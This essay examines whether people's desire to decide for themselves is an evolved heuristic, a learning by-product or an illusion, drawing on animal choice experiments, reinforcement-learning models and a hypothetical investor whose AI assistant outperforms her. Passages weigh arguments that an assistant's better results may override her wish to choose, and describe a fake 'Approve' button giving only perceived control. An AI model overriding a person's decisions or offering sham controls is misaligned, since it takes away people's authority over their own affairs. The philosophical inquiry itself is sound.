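# Is the desire for control only an evolved heuristic or an illusion?

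## The desire to decide for oneself, and four arguments for discounting it

The desire for control is the wish to be the one who decides or acts, beyond wanting a good result. Psychologists and biologists have explained it as a product of evolution, as a result of exaggerated ideas about what one's own choices achieve, and as a wish for the calm that comes with feeling in control. Each explanation suggests an argument that the desire need not be respected for its own sake. These arguments matter in practice whenever another person or a machine could make someone's decisions better than they could themselves.

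Ruth, a hypothetical investor, has saved $200,000 for her retirement in twenty years. Her AI assistant has a long record of managing money well and earns no commission. Ruth has looked at the record and believes it. She expects her savings to grow by 5% a year if the assistant picks the investments and by 4% if she does, which would leave her with $530,660 or $438,225 when she retires. She knows this and still wants to pick the investments herself.

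The example rules out the usual reasons for refusing help. Ruth does not suspect the assistant of making mistakes or of serving its maker. Suppose also that she finds investing dull and has no wish to learn it, since people who insist on choosing may want something other than control. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) lists curiosity and the wish to explore possible outcomes among the rival explanations of a preference for choice. If Ruth still wants to decide when none of these reasons applies, she has a fairly pure desire for control. The roughly 92,400 dollars that she expects to forgo is her control premium, the expected reward that a person gives up to decide personally.

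Ruth is invented, but experiments have found the preference she illustrates. Researchers test for it with a two-stage trial. The subject first picks between a free option, which leads to a further choice between two actions, and a forced option, which leads to one compulsory action. Rats, pigeons, monkeys and people tend to pick the free option. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019), a review of this work, they do so even when choosing takes more effort and the outcome is no better.

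### What the desire is a desire for

*A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than a hundred psychological terms related to control, partly by whether each refers to objective control, subjective control or the experience of control. We have to separate several similar ideas before we can say what Ruth wants.

Actual control is the difference that Ruth's choices make to her savings. Perceived control is her belief that her actions affect what happens, whether or not they do. Suppose the assistant's maker adds a button marked "Approve", but every trade goes through whether or not Ruth presses it. If she believes the button works, she has perceived control over her trades but no actual control. The button is then a placebo control, which is a button or setting that does nothing but that its user believes works.

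She would also have an illusion of control, the belief that one's actions affect an outcome more than they do. The psychologist Ellen Langer demonstrated this illusion in the 1970s. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010), a review of research on the need for control, gives the example of a lottery player who expects better odds from numbers picked personally. The illusion can also be partial. A saver who picks her own funds does affect her returns, but may still overestimate how much her picking helps. Ruth, as described, doesn't make this mistake, because she expects to do worse than the assistant and wants to decide anyway. Experiments are needed to find out how many real people resemble her.

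The desire for control differs from all of these because it is a wish, while they are either facts about influence or beliefs about it. Somebody who feels helpless may still want control badly. Leotti and colleagues also distinguish wanting control from perceiving that one has it.

Freedom from interference, the absence of anyone who blocks or overrules one's choices, is harder to distinguish from control. If Ruth handed her account to the assistant and kept the right to take it back at any time, nobody would be interfering with her, but she would not be picking the investments. People seem to care about these things to different degrees. In a health care survey cited by Leotti and colleagues, 95.6% of 823 participants called it extremely important to have choices, but only 30.3% called it extremely important to make them. The same review counts handing a decision to a trusted friend or doctor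 as exercising control, because the person has chosen to do so. In that broad sense, Ruth could delegate without losing control. But she might want only the final say, or she might want to pick the investments herself, and an arrangement that satisfies one wish can frustrate the other.

The desire for power over others is a separate matter. If Ruth also wanted to run her brother's savings against his will, the reasons for indulging or discounting that wish would have little to do with whether she should decide her own affairs.

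### Ends, means and two senses of "instrumental"

If someone asks Ruth why she wants to decide, she may give a further reason ("I'd feel safer") or none ("I just do"). An instrumental value is something a person wants because it leads to something else they want, and a terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, while his wish that she live would stay as it was. In the essay's formal version a decision-maker rates each action A by its expected utility:

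EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The sum is over the possible outcomes O. U(O) is how much the decision-maker wants an outcome, and P(O | A) is the probability of that outcome given the action. In this example, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug are also 0.9 and 0.3, so the man gives it to her. U assigns no value to penicillin itself. The drug is valuable only because it makes her survival more likely, so a change in the facts can remove that value.

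The same method applies to Ruth's choice. To keep things simple, we can measure utility in thousands of dollars at retirement and treat her expected sums as certain. Delegating then has a utility of 530.66 and deciding for herself has a utility of 438.22, so she delegates if U includes only money. But the description of an outcome can also include how it came about, such as who picked the investments. If we add an amount c to every outcome in which Ruth picked them, she decides for herself whenever 438.22 + c is greater than 530.66, that is, when c is above about 92.4. A positive c is a terminal value placed on control, and it must be at least as large as the control premium she is willing to pay.

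A terminal value need not be absolute. With a c of 100, Ruth keeps the decision at the present odds but would give it up if the assistant could promise her 600,000 dollars. In Yudkowsky's own, more drastic example, a man would let his sister die if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. This doesn't show that he valued her life only as a means.

Terminal value, in this sense, depends on what somebody wants, whereas philosophers use "intrinsic value" for what is worth wanting for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to get what they need, but we can then ask why that is good, and so on until we reach something that is good in itself. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates includes freedom, power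 and self-expression, along with pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Ruth could want control for its own sake even if it had no intrinsic value, and somebody indifferent to control could still have a life in which it was intrinsically valuable.

"Instrumental" has a second sense, and arguments about the desire for control often fail to distinguish the two. So far, "instrumental" has meant that control serves Ruth's own ends. In the evolutionary sense, control is instrumental if wanting it helped her ancestors survive and reproduce. That would be the desire's evolutionary function, the effect for which natural selection kept it. Such a function need not be anyone's purpose. *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014), a paper on how to explain behaviour, separates the internal goals that regulate a person's actions from the external functions of those actions. On its account, a function starts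 as one accidental effect of a trait among many, and becomes a function because it helps to reproduce that trait.

Taste is the standard illustration. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky notes that fifty thousand years ago, human taste buds steered people toward sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. They still do, now that sugar and fat are cheap and often harmful. A person eats ice cream because she likes it, not to store calories for a hungry winter. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with a screwdriver, which was designed for screws but which a child may use as a chisel, since the designer's purpose is not part of the object. His companion essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains how people's purposes came to differ from evolutionary functions. No early brain could work out that eating fatty food in autumn would lead to offspring the following summer,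 so selection produced brains that found fatty food rewarding in itself. Humans have inherited many such rewards and pursue them whether or not doing so still helps reproduction, as when they have sex with contraception.

Suppose that ancestors who controlled their own affairs did better than those who did not, as Leotti and colleagues think likely. The desire for control then has an evolutionary function, but we can't infer from this that Ruth wants control as a means to food, safety or anything else. We also can't infer that she wants it for its own sake, because selection might have given people a desire for food and safety, along with the ability to see that control tends to secure them.

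### Joyce's pill

A debunking argument is an argument that the origin of a belief or desire removes the reason to trust or honour it. Philosophers have made such arguments about religion, colour, mathematics and free will, among other subjects. According to Korman's *Debunking arguments* (2019), they all move from a premise about what explains certain mental states to a negative conclusion about whether those states count as knowledge or justified belief.

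The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the step in 2006 with a story that Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. A man has long believed that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discovers that somebody once slipped him a pill that makes people believe this. Joyce holds that the discovery should undermine the man's faith in his belief, though it does not show the belief to be false. Napoleon did lose, but the pill would have produced the same belief if he had won. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls this kind of process off-track. The man can still justify his belief by checking a history book, which would give him a reason that doesn't depend on the pill.

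Evolution does not automatically work like the pill. Sinclair gives the example of the human ability to judge where boulders are and whether they are moving. This ability also has an evolutionary explanation, but plausibly selection favoured it because people who judged correctly fared better. Joyce thinks moral judgement differs because selection favoured it for the cooperation it produced, regardless of whether the judgements were true. So a debunker needs an evolutionary explanation in which the belief's truth plays no part.

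Joyce also answers the objection that people did not evolve to hold specific beliefs. He imagines a different pill, which gives its taker only a tendency to form beliefs about Napoleon, while chance features of the surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs seem no better justified. This version is closer to the case of control, since Leotti and colleagues hold that the basic need is innate but that cultures differ over which matters belong to a person's own domain. Ruth's general wish to decide might come from her genes, and her particular wish to decide about money from her upbringing. A debunker would want to show that both sources are off-track.

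Ruth has a desire, which cannot be true or false, whereas the man in the pill case has a belief about Waterloo. A debunker must therefore attack something related to her desire, such as her belief that control is worth having or her belief about how much her decisions achieve, or argue that the desire is for something other than what it seems to be for.

### The four arguments

The argument from origin attacks the belief that control is good in itself.

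1. People believe that control is good in itself because natural selection favoured ancestors who were disposed to value it.
2. Selection would have produced this belief whether or not control was good in itself.
3. A belief that comes from an off-track process is unjustified unless the person who holds it has independent support for it.
4. Nobody has independent support for the belief that control is good in itself.
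5. Therefore, the belief is unjustified.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about both what selection favoured in the distant past and what produces people's convictions today. Premise 2 is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Biology can establish what selection rewarded, but whether that made selection insensitive to value depends partly on what value is. Premises 3 and 4 are philosophical. As in the Napoleon example, control could still be good in itself even if the conclusion is true.

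The argument from redundancy does without doubts about justification. It treats control as a tool that something better has replaced.

1. Control matters to people only because of the good results that it brings.
2. What matters only because of its results stops mattering when something else brings better results without it.
3. In some decisions, an AI brings better results than a person's own control does.
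4. Therefore, in those decisions, control no longer matters.

Yudkowsky illustrates the process with a shopper who is leaving to buy chocolate, hears that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's stock, and puts the car keys back. Nobody in that position still wants to make the drive. If people do still want control when it no longer benefits them, defenders of the argument can answer with a general point about values from Gloor's *Means and Ends* (2015), that a means that reliably accompanies an end is easy to mistake for an end. For nearly all of history, people who lost control of their affairs did worse, so they had little occasion to notice whether they cared about control itself or the benefits it brought.

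Premise 1 is an empirical claim about motives, and it depends mostly on the word "only". Premise 3 is also empirical, and the description of Ruth's case assumes it. Premise 2 is philosophical, though nearly true by definition. Somebody might support premise 1 by pointing out that control helped our ancestors survive, but that is "instrumental" in the sense of evolutionary function, and premise 1 is about what people now care about. To connect the two, the argument needs a further premise, that a desire has no claim on anyone once it has outlived its function. That premise is also philosophical, but it is far from true by definition.

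The argument from illusion turns on mistakes about cause and effect.

1. People overestimate how much their own control improves results.
2. They want control because of this overestimate, and would not want it otherwise.
3. A desire that depends on a false belief carries no weight.
4. Therefore, the desire for control carries no weight.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A gambler may overrate his skill with dice and also want to throw them for reasons he would still have after learning about probability. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) describe a research tradition relevant to premise 1. According to that tradition, choosing gives people an illusory sense of control even over something like a lottery. Premise 3 is philosophical, and people already apply it in everyday cases. If someone reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is water,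 a friend does well to ignore their wish to drink it.

The same tradition credits the illusion with benefits to mind and body, and the argument from relief starts from there.

1. What people want, when they want control, is the calm that feeling in control brings.
2. Perceived control brings that calm, with or without actual control.
3. If what a person wants is a feeling, then the feeling satisfies the person, whatever causes it.
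4. Therefore, the feeling of control alone would satisfy people.

For Ruth this means the "Approve" button. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and premise 3 is philosophical. In support of premise 2, Leotti and colleagues report that perceived control can ease people's response to unpleasant events even when they have no true control or never use the control they have. Premise 1 concerns the object of a desire, which is hard to observe. Yudkowsky discusses a claim of the same form, that a mother who wants her son to do well really wants only to believe that he is doing well. Such a mother may behave like one who cares about the boy himself until someone offers them both a comforting falsehood.

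The four arguments conflict, so a debunker could not apply them all to the same desire. The argument from origin accepts that people think control is good in itself and questions whether they are justified in thinking so, whereas the arguments from redundancy and relief deny that people want control for its own sake. A false sense of control discredits the desire in the argument from illusion, but is all that anyone needs in the argument from relief. A debunker could still apply different arguments to different people, or to different parts of one person's motives. Each argument also needs another philosophical premise before it has any bearing on how to treat Ruth, namely that other people may set aside a desire that is unjustified, obsolete, mistaken or satisfiable by a feeling. On a mild version of that premise, such a desire counts for less, and on a strong version it counts for nothing.

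Which description is right matters a great deal for an AI that could make people's decisions. If Ruth wants control only as a means to a comfortable retirement, an assistant that takes over her account gives her more of what she wants. Her protest is then a mistake about her own interests, and the assistant's better means may override her wish for worse ones. If control is one of her terminal values, the assistant cannot serve it by being a better investor, because she wants to be the one who picks. Higher returns might outweigh that loss or compensate her for it, but they cannot replace what she has lost. As the assistant becomes more skilled, she gives up more money by choosing for herself, but the wish is no less hers. In the calculation with c, an assistant that maximises Ruth's utility takes the account if c is left out and leaves it with her if c is 100.

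## Why natural selection might make control rewarding in itself

Leotti and colleagues argue that people are born with the kind of bonus for deciding personally that Ruth's utility may contain. They say animals satisfy a need for control by choosing, much as they satisfy hunger by eating. On their account, animals that believed they could affect their surroundings took on challenges and coped better with stress, so selection made control rewarding and its absence unpleasant. Their evidence is that animals prefer to have a choice, infants protest when they lose control, captive animals do badly, and choosing engages brain regions that process reward.

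### Experiments on rats, pigeons and monkeys

*Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1970 experiment in which Voss and Homzie let rats reach the end of a maze either by a direct path or by one that offered a choice of routes. The rats favoured the path with the choice, although both led to the same outcome. But a branching path is also more varied, so the rats may have liked the variety rather than the choice.

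Work on pigeons gradually removed such differences. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, used a chamber with two white keys below and four coloured keys above. Pecking one white key eventually lit two upper keys, either of which gave food after a fixed interval. Pecking the other lit only one. The pigeons preferred the side that led to two keys, as measured by the share of pecks on each white key. Because two lights also look different from one, Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, lit four upper keys on both sides. Green keys produced food and red keys never did. The free-choice side had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice side had one green and three red, so the two displays matched in number, variety and information. The pigeons still preferred the free-choice side.

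In *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) tested whether pigeons want an alternative that they rarely or never use. They compare this to a diner who nearly always orders seafood and must pick between a restaurant that serves seafood and meat and one that serves only seafood. The pigeons chose between a free side, with a green key that delivered food after 20 seconds and a yellow key that delivered it after 40, and a forced side, with the same green key and a red key that never delivered food. On both sides they pecked almost only the green key and got all their food from it, but they still leaned toward the free side. The preference mostly faded when the experimenters removed the yellow key, and nothing suggested that the red key had been putting the birds off.

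The preference was slight, with about 52.5% of pecks going to the free side. A pigeon would show roughly the same preference for a key that delivered 52.5 meals an hour over one that delivered 47.5. The evidence is also thin. It comes from five birds, two of which became too erratic to finish the tests, and the researchers left two more out of the main results. In *Choosing to Choose* (2013), Goldsmith repeated the 1975 design with six hens. Their preferences moved toward the free side in 38 of 42 changes of condition, but the effect was weaker in two follow-up experiments with altered timing.

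A different sort of unused alternative reversed the preference. In *Escape from Freedom* (Hayes, Kapust and colleagues, 1981), the forced side gave pigeons four seconds' access to food after a delay. The free side offered the same delayed meal or a shorter one immediately. When the immediate meal was reasonably long, the birds took it and preferred the free side. When it was cut to a quarter of a second, they began to wait for the larger meal and strongly preferred the forced side. Neither differences in the food they obtained nor a dislike of having several keys lit explained this. Perhaps resisting the immediate meal was unpleasant. A taste for choice as such would not produce this result, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on the kind of choice on offer.

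Perdue and colleagues ran the study most relevant to delegation. They gave six capuchin and five rhesus monkeys four easy computer tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with a cursor. A monkey could earn up to four food pellets from each task and had to finish all four tasks before starting a new round. At the start of each round, it picked one of two icons, which determined whether the monkey or the computer chose the order of the tasks. The computer either used a random order or repeated the last order the monkey had chosen.

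The monkeys worked through three successive pairs of icons, with about 500 rounds for each pair. By the third pair, all eleven preferred choosing the order of their tasks to having it set at random, and they chose it themselves on between 67% and 99% of rounds. Choosing may have had a practical advantage here, as the paper acknowledges, because a monkey that sets its own order can put the quick tasks first and get its pellets sooner.

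The copied order removes that advantage. It also makes the computer resemble a faithful delegate, since it does what the monkey would have done. The monkeys' preference for choosing was much weaker in this comparison. With the first pair of icons, only one monkey in eleven preferred to choose. With the third, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred to, choosing on 55% to 64% of rounds, but none of the five capuchins still in the experiment did. Perdue and colleagues write that no monkey preferred the copied order, but they tested statistically only for a preference for choosing. With the first pair, a capuchin named Logan chose the order himself on 23% of rounds and another, Nala, on 37%. Chance would almost never produce percentages that low over 480 rounds. The two may have liked the look of one icon, but that could also explain a 55% preference for choosing.

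### Infants, captivity and the brain

Leotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which four-month-old infants learned that their own actions produced a reward. When the researchers broke the connection, the infants became upset, even if the rewards kept coming. Children who have just mastered a skill, such as feeding themselves, also resist adults who try to take over. Four-month-olds are too young to have picked up a cultural ideal of autonomy, so the infants' reaction counts against the view that people learn the desire for control entirely from society. It is weaker evidence that the infants wanted control, because rewards that arrive regardless of what a child does are also harder to predict, and a broken expectation might be enough to upset them. An experimenter could test the two explanations by giving a signal before each uncontrolled reward to make it predictable.

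The evidence from captivity also doesn't separate the effect of control from other effects. Captive species that range widely in the wild pace more and lose more of their young than captive species with small ranges, a pattern not found among free-living animals. When zoos gave animals access to an additional area, the animals paced less, played more and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Leotti and colleagues attribute much of the harm of captivity to lack of control. But the additional area gave the animals more space and more to do as well as more choice, and wide-ranging species may suffer because they cannot roam.

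Brain scans show that the striatum, a region that helps process rewards and learn from them, responds more strongly to a reward after a choice than after a response that involved no choice. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, a cue that a choice is coming also activates it. These findings fit the idea that people find choosing rewarding, but they cannot show that the reward is inborn, because the striatum also responds to money, which people learn to value. Leotti and colleagues note that the striatum also reacts to strong incentives and striking events, so its activity might reflect effort or attention.

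### Why selection would reward a means

The psychologist Robert White proposed a basic drive toward control in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959). Psychologists of his day explained behaviour mainly by drives such as hunger, thirst and sex. White objected that well-fed animals explore and contented infants play with whatever they can reach. He called the drive to affect one's surroundings effectance motivation, and thought that satisfying it produced a feeling of efficacy. He also distinguished the drive's biological function from the motive for acting on it. Play makes a child competent, which helps the child survive, but the child plays because having an effect feels good.

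Why would selection add a feeling of this kind when control is useful only for what it brings? A small example shows how much control is worth. Suppose an ancestor must settle at one of two camp sites, each of which is good with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If she inspects both and picks, she ends up at a bad site only when both are bad:

P(good site) = 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

If someone assigns her a site at random, her chance of a good one is 1/2. If a delegate picks for her, her chance depends on how well the delegate sees and what the delegate wants. A delegate who sees as well as she does and shares her aims also gets her a good site 3/4 of the time. One with unrelated aims gets her a good site half the time, because the site that suits the delegate is no more likely than the other to suit her. An enemy who wants her to do badly gets her a good site only when both are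 good, which is 1/4 of the time. Control therefore raises her chance by 1/2 over an enemy's choice, by 1/4 over an indifferent delegate's, and not at all over a faithful one's.

An ancestor who understood how control helps would not need to like it for its own sake. She could want only surviving children and work out the rest. Economists have studied why selection gave creatures so many other desires. Arthur Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) argues that selection cannot fix the right choice for each gamble in advance, because individuals meet gambles whose odds their ancestors never faced. Selection can fix how much a person likes each kind of outcome, such as a meal, because that outcome contributes to survival in much the same way from one generation to the next. The individual then learns the local odds and picks the gamble with the best prospects.

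Robson's argument accounts for a liking for food, but control is a means of getting food and other things. *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, explains why selection might make such a means rewarding in itself. In their model, individuals who correctly understood how the world works would need only a desire for descendants. Real individuals start with mistaken ideas about what causes what, so selection does better by attaching utility to intermediate steps, in amounts that offset the mistakes.

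The camp sites can show how their model's reasoning would apply to control, although the model itself is about something else. Suppose one potential delegate in five shares the ancestor's aims and the others have unrelated ones. Delegating then gives her a good site with probability 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. Choosing for herself gives 0.75 minus 0.05 for the effort of inspecting, or 0.70, so she should choose. But if she is too trusting and expects 0.75 from any delegate, she will delegate and lose 0.15. A liking for choosing worth 0.20 to her would exactly cancel her overestimate of delegates. She would then rate choosing at 0.90 and delegating at 0.75, and would choose.

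Suppose a descendant inherits the same liking and meets an AI that shares her aims and can inspect three sites instead of two. She knows that the AI would find her a good site with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875. She still rates choosing at 0.90, so she turns the AI down, at a control premium of 0.175. Her liking for control evolved only because control brought good results, yet she wants control even when she knows it will bring worse ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses evolution to support the argument from redundancy, because evolution can favor control for its results and still produce people who care about more than those results.

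Computer scientists have watched likings for means emerge in simulations. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), separate the fitness of an artificial agent from the rewards it learns from. F(h) is the fitness of a life history h, and r is a reward function, a rule that assigns the agent a reward in each situation. The best reward function r* is the one that gives the highest expected fitness over the environments the agent may be born into:

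r* = argmax over r of E[F(h) | r]

The researchers tested many reward functions and compared the fitness of the resulting agents. In one experiment, the agent lived on a small grid with two boxes that it could learn to open, and its fitness was the amount of food it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life and held food afterwards. The reward functions that led to the most eating also rewarded opening boxes. Agents with such a reward practised on empty boxes and had the skill when the food arrived, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating had no reason to practise. The following year, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis, traced the advantage of such extra rewards to the agent's limitations. An agent with unlimited ability to plan and learn would do best if its reward were fitness alone.

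These models show that selection could have produced a liking for control, but not that it did. In the camp example, selection could instead have corrected the ancestor's belief. A suspicious ancestor who expected 0.55 from a delegate would choose for herself even if she didn't like choosing. Her descendants would behave like people who like control until they met a delegate with an excellent record, and then they would hand over the decision.

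### What different origins imply for a trusted delegate

A preference for control could have arisen in several ways, which have different implications for someone like Ruth, whose assistant has proved its skill and has no interests that conflict with hers.

Selection may have favoured control because it generally led to better results. If Ruth inherited a wariness of delegates, the assistant's record should satisfy her. If she instead inherited a fixed liking for control, she will keep giving things up for it until what she gives up matters more to her than control does.

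Selection may instead have favoured keeping options open. An animal whose needs change does better with an alternative available, even one it rarely uses. The pigeons' preference for a yellow key that they hardly ever pecked fits this explanation well. Someone with this preference has no objection to a delegate she can dismiss. For example, Ruth would let the assistant invest her savings but would refuse a contract that bound her for twenty years.

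Having control also helps us learn what causes what. A person who watches others fish may notice that certain places and big catches go together, but one who moves the net can find out whether the place makes the difference. Animals seem to value what they learn by acting. *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* (Carder and Berkowitz, 1970) found that rats preferred earning their food to getting it free, provided the work was not too hard. In *Contrafreeloading for movies*, Japanese macaques kept working to see films while other films played for free. The usual explanation is that working for a reward yields information about where it comes from. If this explained Ruth's desire for control, she would resist the assistant while she had something to learn and lose interest once she understood the market. But the monkeys in Perdue's experiment increasingly preferred choosing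 the order of their tasks to having a random order, even across about 1,500 rounds of familiar tasks, when they had little left to learn.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm suggests a more social origin. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he describes how people in foraging societies band together against anyone who tries to rule them. They mock or ignore the would-be leader, and in extreme cases expel or kill him. Boehm believes humans inherited tendencies both to dominate and to resent domination. A desire with this origin would depend on who was deciding and what standing that gave them. Ruth might accept an assistant that followed her instructions but object to an equally skilled one that overruled her for her own good. She might not mind if impersonal rules fixed her investments. Resentment of domination cannot explain the pigeons' behavior, since no rival was dominating them, but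 it could add something to the human desire that would not show up in the animal experiments.

Culture also shapes the desire for control. Leotti and colleagues say that young children in diverse cultures value personal autonomy, but they expect learning to alter how much people want to exercise control. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave puzzles to children in California and told some of them that their mothers had picked which ones they would do. Anglo-American children worked hardest on puzzles they had picked themselves, and Asian-American children on those they thought their mothers had picked. Iyengar and Lepper measured motivation to do the puzzles and didn't ask the children whether they wanted to choose. Still, the results suggest that upbringing can make a trusted person's choice as good as one's own, or better. If Ruth owes her desire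 mainly to her culture, someone raised elsewhere might welcome the same assistant.

### A by-product of learning

All of these accounts assume that wanting control was useful, or that a society had some reason to teach it. *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (Cockburn, Collins and Frank, 2014) argues that the preference is a side effect of the way brains learn from rewards. *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) explains the 2014 paper's experiment. Subjects learned the value of six symbols by repeatedly choosing between pairs. On other trials they saw pairs from a second set of six and had to take whichever symbol was marked. Each forced trial replayed one of the subject's own free trials, so the two sets gave identical experience of wins and losses. The subjects then chose between symbols from the first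 set and their counterparts in the second. They preferred the symbols from the first set, but only among the three that won more often than they lost.

The explanation starts from a standard learning rule. A learner holds an estimate V of an option's value, receives a reward r, and moves the estimate by a fraction α of the surprise:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Cockburn and colleagues propose that when a learner has chosen freely and the outcome is better than expected, the brain multiplies the adjustment to the option's learned value, V, by some factor k greater than 1. If an option gives a reward of 1 on 80% of trials and 0 on the rest, V settles around 0.8 after forced trials. With free choice and k = 1.5, upward and downward adjustments balance when 0.8 × 1.5 × (1 − V) = 0.2 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.86. The learner therefore values the option more for having picked it, even though the rewards are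 the same. This simple rule would also inflate the value of bad options, but the subjects did not favor bad options for having picked them. The full model has separate brain pathways for learning what to take and what to avoid.

The model has some independent support. Its makers did not design it to explain a love of choice. Cockburn told Brown University (2014) that they expected the effect to emerge from a model of credit assignment, which is working out which action led to a reward. The subjects' preferences also varied with a gene related to the brain chemical dopamine. People with one variant favoured freely chosen symbols most strongly when these gave a reward 80% of the time, and the others when they gave one 60% of the time. But Niv and colleagues point out that the genetic result does not show how free choice strengthens learning. People may simply be more attentive when they must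 choose well to earn a reward than when they follow instructions.

Artificial learners can overvalue choice for another reason. Q-learning, a common method by which programs learn from trial and error, rates a situation by the highest of its estimates for the available actions. Estimates contain errors, and the highest one tends to be too high, as Hado van Hasselt discusses in *Double Q-learning* (2010). Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The higher estimate is 0.6 three times out of four, so the program rates the situation at 0.55 on average. With only one action available, the average would be 0.5. The arithmetic resembles that of the camp sites, but inspecting camp sites led to better ones, whereas the program gains nothing from having a second action.

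If animals overvalued choice for this reason, the preference should grow with the number of options, since three such actions would average 0.575. The evidence is mixed. Catania, de Souza and Ono say that pigeons' preference does not reliably increase with more alternatives. But Perdue and colleagues report that Suzuki found an increase in monkeys, and Goldsmith reports that Suzuki found one in people. Niv and colleagues considered a similar explanation of Cockburn's result, that random fluctuations in value favour whichever option a person picks. They expected this to produce the largest bias among poor options, but the experiment found the bias among good ones.

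On either by-product account, a delegate's honesty and skill make no difference. Niv and colleagues imagine an airline that knows a passenger's tastes and serves exactly the meal they would have picked. The forced trials in Cockburn's experiment resembled this situation, and people still valued the good symbols they were assigned less than those they had chosen. On this view, Ruth would prefer her own funds to identical ones bought by the assistant. She might be just as fond of her funds if her choice had been only for show. Niv and colleagues half-jokingly recommend letting children "freely" choose a toy when only one is available.

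### Adaptation or by-product?

A liking for control is an adaptation if selection kept it because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and a by-product if it came with something else that selection kept, such as an efficient way of learning.

Pigeons, rats, monkeys and people all show a preference for choice. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so the preference may be very old or may have evolved more than once. But all these animals also learn from rewards, and a side effect of reward learning would be just as widespread. The range of species therefore doesn't settle whether selection favored the preference itself. Even if Cockburn and colleagues are right about how the brain comes to overvalue free choices, selection may still have kept the amplified learning partly because animals that overvalued choice did better.

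Another possibility, which Catania and Sagvolden allowed, is that their pigeons had learned during their own lives that a free choice more often includes what they want at the moment. Catania, de Souza and Ono doubt this because a bird that had learned the benefit of alternatives should want more of them. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes it as still debatable whether even Voss and Homzie's rats valued choice in itself.

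If a liking for control evolved because it helps get results, it should be strongest where control makes the most difference. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* cites a study in which people's preference for free choice was stronger when the options led to more distinct outcomes. But someone with no inborn liking for control might show the same pattern by working out when a choice was worth having. If the preference is instead a by-product of the kind Cockburn and colleagues describe, it should depend on a history of pleasant surprises after free choices, and an animal that has never had any should not show it. The experiments described here included no such animal, since the pigeons, the monkeys and even the four-month-old infants had all learned to obtain rewards by their own actions before their preferences were measured.

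Biology therefore supports only part of the argument from origin. The animal experiments make it likely that something inherited contributes to the wish to choose, but a pigeon that tends to choose the side with more working keys presumably has no beliefs about what is good in itself. If the wish is a by-product, the argument's first premise, that selection favoured a disposition to value control, is false. A debunker could revise the premise to say that the belief that control is good in itself results from a quirk of reward learning. That would still be an off-track process, because the quirk would make people value their own choices whether or not the belief was true.

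## What people give up in order to decide for themselves

How the desire for control originated doesn't settle whether people now want control for its own sake. A more direct test is to remove everything else people could gain from control and see whether they still want it. If Ruth wants control only to get a larger pension, she shouldn't care who picks between two equally good funds, and she should give up the decision if keeping it costs her even a dollar. If she pays to keep it, she wants something besides the money.

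### Choosing between equal rewards

Jérôme Munuera and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind for *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*. On each trial, the subject chose either a free option, which let her pick one of two abstract images, or a forced option, which made her click on an image the computer had selected. Either way, the image could then produce a reward, shown as a large green euro sign. Before each test, the subjects practised both options equally often, so they had a fair idea of how likely each image was to produce a reward.

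The first experiment had 58 subjects. In one block of trials, every image gave a reward half the time. In another, the forced image always gave a reward, as did one of the free images, but the other free image never did. Choosing freely could not improve a subject's chance of a reward, and in the latter block it could reduce it if she clicked on the wrong image. Subjects still took the free option on 64% of trials overall, and they took it about as often when a wrong click would lose them the reward as when all the images were equally good. Because of occasional wrong clicks in the latter block, free choices there were rewarded 98.9% of the time, compared with 100% for forced ones.

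The second experiment measured how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves. Another 36 people could take a free option, in which the better image gave a reward 75% of the time, or a forced one. When the forced image also gave a reward 75% of the time, they took the free option on 68% of trials. This fell to 49% when the forced image gave a reward 85% of the time and to 39% at 95%. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average subject would have been indifferent at 88%, where the forced option was worth 17% more than the free one. On the same scale, Ruth's premium of about $92,400 comes to 21%.

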